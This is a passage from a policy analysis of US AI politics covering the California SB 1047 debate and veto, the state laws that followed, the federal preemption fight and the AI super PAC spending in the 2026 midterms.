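Local votes were much less partisan. On election day, voters sided against data centres on 40 of 41 local measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 restrictions, including five complete bans, and rejected 13 proposals in the industry's favour. Nine of these 40 votes were only advisory. Six earlier votes in 2026 also went against data centres.

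Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told a panel, according to Mills, that Democrats and Republicans differed little in the areas passing restrictions. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll also opposed a new data centre in their area, and most of them still voted Republican.

People's views of data centres and of AI are connected. CBS found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. Buchanan heard people in his focus groups call the buildings "soulless" and wonder whether companies would use them for surveillance. Still, a Republican who votes to keep a data centre out of her county is using the power of local voters, which she already trusts, so her vote is weak evidence of whether she would give a federal agency power over OpenAI.

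### Testing for party cues

Trump supports data centres, so the Republicans who opposed them were disagreeing with him. This suggests his influence on Republicans' views has limits, at least when a data centre would be built near their homes. But nobody knows how many more Republicans would have opposed data centres if he had opposed them too.

Texas might offer a better test of whether voters follow their party's leaders, because its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, changed sides, but his influence would still be hard to isolate. He had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development" and then announced in 2026 that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres. If Texas Republicans had then turned against data centres faster than Republicans in similar states, they might have been following him. However, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought Abbott changed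 because the public already had. To check, a pollster would need to have asked the same Texans before and after the announcement. Even then, Abbott's opponent was attacking data centres in the same months, which could also have changed their views.

The Axios Harris gap has a similar problem. It widened after Trump took office, but the companies also changed over those two years, and Democrats might have come to view OpenAI less favorably without any signal from their party.

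Toscano and Stone's experiment doesn't settle the question either. They varied the candidate's party and position at random, which let them measure how an AI policy affects a candidate's popularity, but a test of party cues has to measure how a politician affects a policy's popularity. They also showed people quotations from Hawley, Andreessen and others without the speakers' names, and 44% agreed with Hawley's attack on AI. If they had given the names to a random half, they could have seen whether Republicans liked Hawley's words better when they knew a Republican senator had said them.

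In a sound experiment, researchers would describe one plan, such as a licence for models above a set computing threshold, in the same words to everyone. A random third would hear that Trump supports it, another third that leading Democrats do, and the last third would hear no name. The researchers would record people's party beforehand, so that the endorsement couldn't affect their answer. They would need a lot of Republicans, because with 500 in each group, a difference of less than about 6 points could easily be chance.

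The endorsements would also have to be believable. Some people would doubt that Trump supports a licence, because he has resisted mandatory rules, and the researchers would have to tell everyone afterwards what was invented. A voluntary testing plan like the one in his June order would avoid both problems, since he did endorse it and some Democrats support testing too.

Finally, the researchers should ask people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. A Republican who supports the plan only after hearing Trump's name may trust him to run it, and it is reasonable to judge a plan partly by who will run it. If hearing his name also makes her think AI is more dangerous, she has taken her view of the technology from him as well.

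## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier AI models, before either national party had much of a record on the subject. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Democrats, AI companies and prominent scientists were each divided over it and gave their reasons in public. The dispute is therefore a good test of whether ideology, money, local interest or fear of AI best explains a person's position.

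### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about a fifth of that computing, by outside estimates. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) took over responsibility only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

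Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a written safety plan with any trade secrets removed. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm". Critical harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or crimes a model committed with little human supervision. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere didn't count.

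The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent these harms, and could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of them. From 2026 it would have to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and a court order to stop the violation.

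### Was it a licence?

The final text of SB 1047 never requires a developer to get the government's permission, though some opponents called it licensing. The developer decides whether its model is safe enough and sends the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after release.

Earlier versions of the bill gave officials a larger role. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, describes a new state body to oversee the development of powerful models. Developers would still have certified the safety of their own models, but to that body and under penalty of perjury, which was one of Ball's complaints.

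Legislators amended the bill ten times, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The most important changes came in August, partly at Anthropic's request. Wiener dropped the new body and the perjury penalty. He also narrowed the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred, and asked developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

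Critics could still argue that the law might expand. Under the final bill, a state agency would update the computing threshold every year and write binding rules for audits, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The $100 million minimum limited how far the agency could go. Ball and Cowen's warning about regulators therefore still had some basis as a prediction of what the law might become, though it did not describe the bill as written.

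The text gives more support to the complaint about open weights. The shutdown duty no longer covered copies outside the developer's control, but the duty to take reasonable care still did, including when an outsider cheaply modified a published model, even by removing its safeguards. Publishing a model that was dangerous without its safeguards might therefore have been illegal.

### Who took which side

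*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, names three sponsors with different concerns. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group Hendrycks runs, spoke of critical harm from powerful models. Encode Justice, a youth campaign that later became Encode AI, wanted protection from AI-related harm in general. Economic Security California Action made the progressive case for holding large technology companies accountable for their "outsized influence and unchecked power".

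Hinton and Bengio, the most cited researchers in the field, backed the bill because they thought the risks were serious. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members had gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI copies of performers, and the service workers' union SEIU also backed it. Elon Musk wrote that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill, explaining that he had favoured AI regulation for over 20 years.

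Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm Marc Andreessen co-founded, opposed the bill, arguing that it would burden start-ups and open-source developers. Meta said it would discourage companies from publishing models by making them responsible for what other people did with them. OpenAI said that the federal government should make rules about national security and that the bill would drive engineers and founders out of California. Wiener pointed out that moving wouldn't exempt them, because the bill also covered companies elsewhere that did business in the state.

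Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, feared that the bill would damage open research and universities. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, agreed with her and called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed. Several other California Democrats in Congress also asked Newsom to veto it.

In July, Anthropic said it would support the bill if Wiener changed it to rely less on state supervision before a disaster and more on lawsuits after one. After Wiener made many of these changes, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain.

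### How the legislators voted

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records a 48 to 16 vote on SB 1047 on 28 August. It lists members by name, so the vote can be broken down by party.

| | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46 | 7 | 9 |
| Republicans | 2 | 9 | 6 |

Predicting that every Democrat would vote yes and every Republican would vote no is correct for 55 of the 64 members who voted. This is only moderately better than predicting that everyone would vote yes, which is correct for 48.

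Seven Democratic votes against a bill was unusual. The Journal records votes on about 40 other bills from the same part of the day, and no more than two Democrats voted against any one of them. One of those bills, on deceptive AI content in elections, had no Democratic opponents, so disagreement about regulating AI in general doesn't explain the split over SB 1047.

Opposition in the Senate grew even though the bill became milder. Senators passed it 32 to 1 in May and approved the much weaker final version 30 to 9 in August. Between the votes, technology companies lobbied heavily and members of Congress spoke out against the bill, so senators who had barely noticed it in May had to take a side. Jacobson and colleagues found a similar change in Illinois, where an early agreement on AI broke down when legislators returned to the subject.

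Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows that Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat, supported the bill in committee in May, as did the other four Democrats there. Both Republicans didn't vote. In August, Becker voted against the bill. His district includes Menlo Park, where Meta has its headquarters, so local interest may have changed his mind. Evan Low, an Assembly Democrat from Silicon Valley, also voted no.

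But local interest does not explain the votes in other districts. Matt Haney, who represents the half of San Francisco where OpenAI and Anthropic have their offices, voted yes. So did Marc Berman, whose district includes Mountain View, where Google is based, even though Google opposed the bill. Jasmeet Bains, a Democrat from the farming and oil country around Bakersfield, voted no, though the area has no large AI company to protect.

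### Which explanation does best?

The table shows what each explanation predicts for eight of the main participants. An asterisk marks a wrong prediction, and a dash means there is no clear prediction.

| Participant | Actual position | Ideology | Financial interest | Home district | Belief about the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener | Support | Support | – | Oppose* | Support |
| Elon Musk | Support | Oppose* | Oppose* | – | Support |
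| Anthropic | Cautious support | – | – | – | Support |
| SAG-AFTRA | Support | Support | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | Oppose | – | Oppose | – | Support* |
| Meta | Oppose | – | Oppose | – | Oppose |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose | – | Oppose |
| Nancy Pelosi | Oppose | Support* | – | Oppose | – |

Ideology doesn't explain Musk's support for SB 1047 or Pelosi's opposition to it. Musk had endorsed Trump the month before and often attacks regulation, while Pelosi has supported federal regulation for decades. Local interest explains Pelosi's position better, since her district is in San Francisco, but Wiener represents the same city and wrote the bill. Some people also suggested that Pelosi wanted to weaken Wiener because he might run against her daughter for her seat. According to KQED, she denied it and said her opposition had nothing to do with elections.

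Financial interest explains well why some companies opposed SB 1047. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* adds some evidence, reporting that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also lobbied against a bill on discrimination by AI. Doubts about catastrophic risk can't explain their opposition to that bill, which had nothing to do with catastrophes. They may have thought both bills were badly written, but a wish to avoid state rules is a simpler explanation.

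Financial interest doesn't explain Musk's support for SB 1047 so easily, because his company, xAI, was building models that would soon pass the bill's threshold. Cynics replied that he wanted to slow down OpenAI, which he was suing. But the bill would have bound xAI too, and a company trying to catch up usually has less money to spare for compliance.

Financial interest doesn't help much in explaining Anthropic's position, because it could have led the company to support or oppose the bill. The bill would have cost Anthropic money and exposed it to lawsuits, but it would also have made rivals adopt safety practices that Anthropic already had. Employees who defied their companies are a better test of whether financial interest explains views on SB 1047. More than 100 current and former staff of leading AI companies signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill, and many of them presumably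 owned shares in companies that wanted him to veto it.

Beliefs about AI risk fail to predict only one position on the bill, OpenAI's. Altman had signed a public statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, yet the company opposed the bill. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a person can believe in a danger and think that a state is the wrong government to deal with it. Altman had asked the US Senate, not California, for a licensing scheme. But a company that says this should support a strong federal law, and OpenAI's later record on that belongs with the discussion of who changed position.

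Scientists also split over the bill according to how much danger they saw in AI. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio fear that people could lose control of AI and backed the bill. LeCun, who thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated, opposed it. He was also Meta's chief AI scientist, so the influence of his beliefs can't be separated from that of his interests. The same is true of Andreessen, whose politics, investments and optimism about AI all led him to oppose the bill.

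Eight participants are too few for a firm ranking, and what people say about risk is weaker evidence than what they do, since a company that expects to lose money from regulation has a reason to call the danger small. Still, most of the people who supported the bill against their party's usual views or their own financial interests had been worried about AI for years. Party remains the best available guide for legislators, few of whom had said much about the risk before.

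### The veto and the laws that Newsom signed

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, such as one involving sensitive data. He did not oppose all state regulation of AI, and had signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month.

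Newsom's point about size resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument that a small model can outperform a larger one. But it is a reason to cover more models, and the law he signed a year later exempts more developers, which suggests that his concern about size wasn't the main obstacle. He had also mentioned that California is home to most of the world's leading AI companies, and those companies objected to the duties in the bill, not to its narrowness.

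After the veto, Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a group on frontier AI policy. Its June 2025 report recommended openness about safety practices, reporting of serious incidents, whistleblower protection and independent checks. Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to follow much of this advice. The bill could go ahead because the US Senate voted 99 to 1 that July against a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, as The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reported.

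Wiener was still negotiating with technology companies in late August, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement in September, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with language based on SB 53. Both SB 53 and the revised RAISE Act require far less than SB 1047 would have.

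| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
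| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI and Meta didn't endorse it, but both responded politely after Newsom signed it, and OpenAI also accepted New York's amended law. The companies were more receptive because the new laws replaced a duty to prevent harm with a duty to publish a safety plan and follow it. The leading companies had already promised governments that they would publish such plans, so the laws mostly made those promises binding. Progressives had predicted that rules acceptable to the largest companies would look like this.

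The laws still have some value, because a company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead, but it can be fined under SB 53 for breaking its published plan. However, a million-dollar fine is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, let alone one with billions. The attorney general also can't use SB 53 to stop a company that publishes a weak plan and follows it.

Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed even to this lighter approach, arguing that California was still regulating how companies develop AI and that a patchwork of state laws would hurt start-ups. SB 53 places its main duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue, so its direct cost to start-ups is small. The firm's objection seems to reflect a principle about who should regulate, or a fear of what the states will do next, more than that cost. The firm was also a main funder of Leading the Future,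 a political group that targeted Bores when he ran for Congress. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also funded the group.

#### The return of audits

Audits have come back to California in a form that companies can more easily accept, such as SB 813, the voluntary scheme that Newsom signed in September 2026. As introduced by Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan in 2025, the related bill AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by them.

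Someone who fears corporations will notice that SB 813 lets the companies most in need of an audit decline it, which SB 1047 would not have allowed. Pressure from customers and insurers could lead more companies to accept audits, but the least careful developers might still find customers who don't ask for one.

Illinois legislators also took up frontier AI in 2026, with SB 315. Each new state law gives developers another set of definitions and deadlines. A company may have 15 days to report an incident in California but only 72 hours to report the same incident in New York. Companies that would accept either rule still have a reason to want a single rule from Congress, and companies that dislike both have a reason to hope the federal rule will be weaker.

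## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Since at least the spring of 2025, companies have been asking Congress to preempt state AI laws and set a single national rule. Some people who distrust Washington have sided with federal power in this dispute, while many who usually want strong federal regulation have defended the states.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* classes this as express preemption, in which Congress names the laws it overrides instead of leaving courts to look for conflicts. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP's *Proposed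 moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. By then the clause covered only AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state criminal penalties.

Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on federal money. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. His committee's version involved $500 million of new money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, and critics feared it would also put the rest of the $42 billion programme at risk.

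Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of a musician's voice, and laws that protect children. Blackburn backed out and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July 2025, according to the floor log in Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no.

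The vote makes the moratorium look less popular than it was, because senators had little reason to vote for it once it was going to lose. Cruz voted to remove it, but claimed that his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck to it, as Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, also thought it might have survived a vote a few hours earlier.

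### Why so many kinds of people opposed it

Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led most Republican governors in signing a letter against the moratorium. She defended states' right to regulate AI. Blackburn gave a more practical reason, saying that Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and deepfakes while states had acted. Other Republicans worried about their states' broadband money, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

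Forty state attorneys general from both parties also wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium. They enforce state consumer laws, so it would have reduced their own power as well as their residents' protection. *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (2025), a legal commentary, predicted that they would keep using general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices whatever Congress did.

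Some parents also opposed the moratorium. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that it would let companies sell dangerous products with no rules. Populists such as Hawley and Bannon saw it as a favour to Big Tech, as did the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. Unions feared job losses. The Teamsters, whose members include truck drivers, had been backing state bills to require a human in heavy self-driving trucks. AI safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted to protect California and New York bills on catastrophic risk, because Congress had passed nothing comparable.

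The moratorium's opponents agreed about very little else. A governor who thought Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination was foolish could still side with a union that wanted more laws like it, because the moratorium was so broad that nearly every opponent stood to lose a state law they supported. The moratorium also offered no federal protection in return, which was Steyer's main complaint.

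A narrower proposal could therefore have split the opponents of preemption. Cruz's compromise offered something to Blackburn, the musicians and the parents, but nothing to people worried about jobs or catastrophe. Critics said a state could lose even an exempted law if that law placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to Brown and O'Brien, and companies would have argued in court that many laws did.

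Sanders's stand on states' rights seems sincere, since the moratorium came from her own party and she had worked for the president who supported it. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, also objected to preemption, calling a later attempt a subsidy to Big Tech. But governors who defend states' rights also defend the power of their own office, so the principle is easier to see in people who dislike a state law but still defend the state's right to pass it.

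### The case for one national rule

A company trains a frontier model once, and people in every state use it over the internet. A developer can't easily train a different model for each state, the way a car maker can sell a different engine in California. In practice the developer will follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so California legislators, whom no Texan elected, would decide what Texans can use. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce partly to stop states from burdening each other's trade.

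Altman told Cruz at a hearing in May 2025 that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. Small companies would find it even harder. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, says some might stop offering services in states where compliance is difficult. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Schruers also pointed to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it.

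State laws conflict when a company cannot obey both of them. New York and California set different deadlines for reporting an incident, but a developer that always meets the shorter one satisfies both. The number of contradictions between state laws therefore matters more than the number of laws. Frontier developers face few contradictions so far, partly because New York based its final law on California's. Companies that make products for children or sell hiring software have a stronger complaint.

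CCIA, a tech trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, so over 90% of the savings would disappear if state laws barely slow adoption.

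Supporters of preemption also say a patchwork of state laws will help China catch up. A broad state law could discourage hospitals and factories from using AI, which would hurt the economy. But a state law that requires a company with $500 million in revenue to publish a safety plan will hardly slow it down, and a federal law with the same requirement would cost it about as much. Competition with China is therefore a reason for light rules, whether they are state or federal.

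Opponents of preemption call the states "laboratories of democracy", where legislators can try different rules and Congress can copy what works. This is a good argument for state rules on deepfakes or fraud, because a mistake mostly affects the state that made it. It is weaker for catastrophes, which cross state lines. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose bill the White House opposed, would leave those to the federal government. People who fear a catastrophe should therefore prefer a strong federal law to fifty state ones, but Congress could block state laws without passing a strong law of its own.

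### Libertarians who side with Washington

Many libertarians and free-market writers supported the moratorium. In May 2025 Thierer and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier wrote in Lawfare that Congress should get serious about preemption, and an article in Reason called a ten-year pause on state laws the smart move. Supporters reconcile this position with their distrust of central power by arguing that they want to limit state governments too.

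The 2025 moratorium fits this reply well because it would have created no agency and given no federal official power over any developer. Airline deregulation is a good precedent. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it also stopped states from regulating fares and routes, so that they couldn't bring back the controls it was removing. The man in the worked example fears officials who abuse their power, and under a moratorium fewer officials would have power over AI.

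The reply is much less convincing when preemption comes with a federal regulator. Ball warned that a single regulator would give every interest group one place to ask for restrictions. It would also give a president who wants leverage over AI companies one place to get it. When fifty states regulate separately, no single official can control the whole industry, though California's government can come close.

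Libertarians also usually value competition between states because people and businesses can leave a badly run one. Leaving works poorly against state AI laws, because a developer that moves its offices to Texas must still obey California's law if it wants Californian customers. A libertarian can therefore reasonably doubt that federalism protects anyone from bad rules on frontier models.

The new Congress will test which principle matters most to supporters of federal preemption. Suppose Democrats wrote a national AI law that was stricter than most state laws and replaced them. Supporters who want one national market should accept it, while those who want as little regulation as possible should prefer to leave the issue to the states. Either position is respectable, but anyone who changes sides at that point was never mainly concerned with which level of government should regulate AI. Progressives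 who defended states' rights in 2025 would face the same test if a federal law overrode weak rules in Florida.

### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 Republican leaders in the House tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump had called for one federal standard in place of 50 state ones. Governors and state legislators from both parties objected again, and the leaders left preemption out of the text they released in early December.

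Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some broadband money to any state whose AI laws counted as "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Senate had removed a similar funding condition from the budget bill five months earlier. Libertarians who supported the moratorium have good reason to oppose the order's condition, since a president who can call a law onerous can threaten to withhold money from any state he dislikes.

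Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president can't cancel state laws. The government must persuade a judge that a law breaks the Constitution or conflicts with a federal one, which will often be hard. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, even though nearly all of that pork comes from elsewhere. The commerce argument for preemption may therefore be a good reason for Congress to act but unlikely to succeed in court until it does.

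There was also no federal AI statute for state laws to conflict with, so the administration looked for a conflict with older federal law. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about state laws like the one Colorado passed to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Under the statement, federal law would override such a law wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to do this.

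Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on the lawsuits that xAI and the Justice Department brought against it. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on giving people notice, on 14 May. EPIC said it removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may only have sped up the change, since Polis had asked for revisions from the day he signed the original. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in the same year as Colorado's replacement, although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

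### Two bills from Congress

In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 4 June, two days after Trump's order on early access to frontier models, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They said AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

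According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the draft bill would, for three years, preempt state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. States could still apply their general laws, regulate how people use AI and let victims sue. In exchange, developers with over $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors. Fines could reach $1 million a day, whereas California's law allows at most $1 million per violation.

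The bipartisan House draft bill offered people who feared catastrophe something that the 2025 moratorium had denied them. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. Industry, civil-society and labour groups also opposed the bill, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

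Broadband Breakfast reports that on 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that companies would use the preemption clause to challenge other state laws in court. This is a reasonable worry. For example, a state might forbid companies to offer minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law would be written as a rule on how companies deploy their models, but a developer may have to change its model's training to comply, so a company could argue that the law regulates development.

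Fiefia also calls three years "a lifetime in AI". Temporary preemption can last longer than planned. In 1998 Congress barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. A judge might have to decide whether a ban on "new" obligations affects a law already in force. States would keep their rules on protecting minors, so most parents' groups would lose little. People who want stronger state safety laws would lose the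 most.

### What voters say

Poll results on preemption depend heavily on the question asked. Politico's 2026 poll seemed to show support for federal rules, while the Institute for Family Studies' survey seemed to show support for state rules, probably because they asked different things. In an earlier institute poll, published in November 2025, opponents of putting preemption in the defence bill outnumbered supporters by about three to one, though some opponents may have disliked the use of the defence bill more than preemption itself.

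None of these questions offers a choice between a weak federal law and a stronger state one, which is the choice that matters to California and New York. A pollster could ask each respondent twice which law should apply if the two differ, once with the federal law stricter and once with the state law stricter, in random order. People who choose the federal law both times want one rule, while those who switch care more about how strict the rule is.

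Where people live also seems to matter. In Toscano and Stone's experiment, backing preemption hurt Republican candidates in the most Republican states but helped them in Democratic ones. A Republican in Los Angeles may favor preemption because it moves power from Newsom's officials to Trump's, whom she trusts more. She could change her mind after the next presidential election.

### The rival super PACs

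Two super PAC networks fought over AI in 2026. Super PACs are political groups that may spend unlimited money on elections but can't give it directly to candidates. Leading the Future, which Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped fund, wants light federal regulation. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. Public First supports stricter rules, and its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

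Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that none of it was spent on elections. The condition may not achieve much, because a gift for other work can free other donors' money for elections.

The totals below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which uses Public First's own figure for its spending. Two races in which Leading the Future backed a candidate were still undecided at the time.

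| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Winners among the candidates it backed | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's better record mostly reflects the races it chose. It backed many candidates in safe seats, and Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. Its largest bet in the general election was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that an allied group spent $4.8 million on her, though NDTV Profit gives $4.1 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of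 the Republicans that AI super PACs backed lost. That is hard to reconcile with 41 wins out of 48 unless Stan's claim covers a smaller group, such as candidates in close races.

Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost his primary in June even though Public First spent nearly twice as much on him as Leading the Future spent against him. Leading the Future's spending therefore can't explain his defeat by itself. The prospect of $8 million in hostile advertising could still frighten other legislators. But Leading the Future also lost some support because of the fight. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman dropped a plan to give the group a second $25 million, and Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

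The candidates the network supported did not always agree with it either. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Public First, by contrast, helped elect Scott Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel to the House, where both will vote on preemption that would threaten state laws or bills they wrote.

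### A ceiling or a floor

On 19 November, about two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would turn the preemption clause into a floor. States could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does, just as they can set a minimum wage above the national one, and only weaker laws would be preempted. The July version was a ceiling, because it barred states from adding to the federal duties it covered.

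Under a federal floor, the industry would lose most of what it wanted, since developers would still have to follow California's rules wherever they were stricter. Butler thinks a good enough federal law would solve this, because few states would need to go further if Congress copied the strongest state protections, and courts could settle any direct conflicts. Schruers wants one standard for all 50 states, which a floor can't guarantee.

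A court would also have to decide which state laws are "more protective". Suppose a state required developers to publish their safety tests in full, while the federal law let them remove details that could help an attacker. The public would learn more under the state's law, but the published details might make a biological or cyber attack easier.

Politico has reported that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so she will have to introduce it again. Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 they need to end debate on most bills, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Democrats can easily block a federal ceiling, which would bar stricter state laws, but they need Republican votes to pass a federal floor,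 which would allow them.

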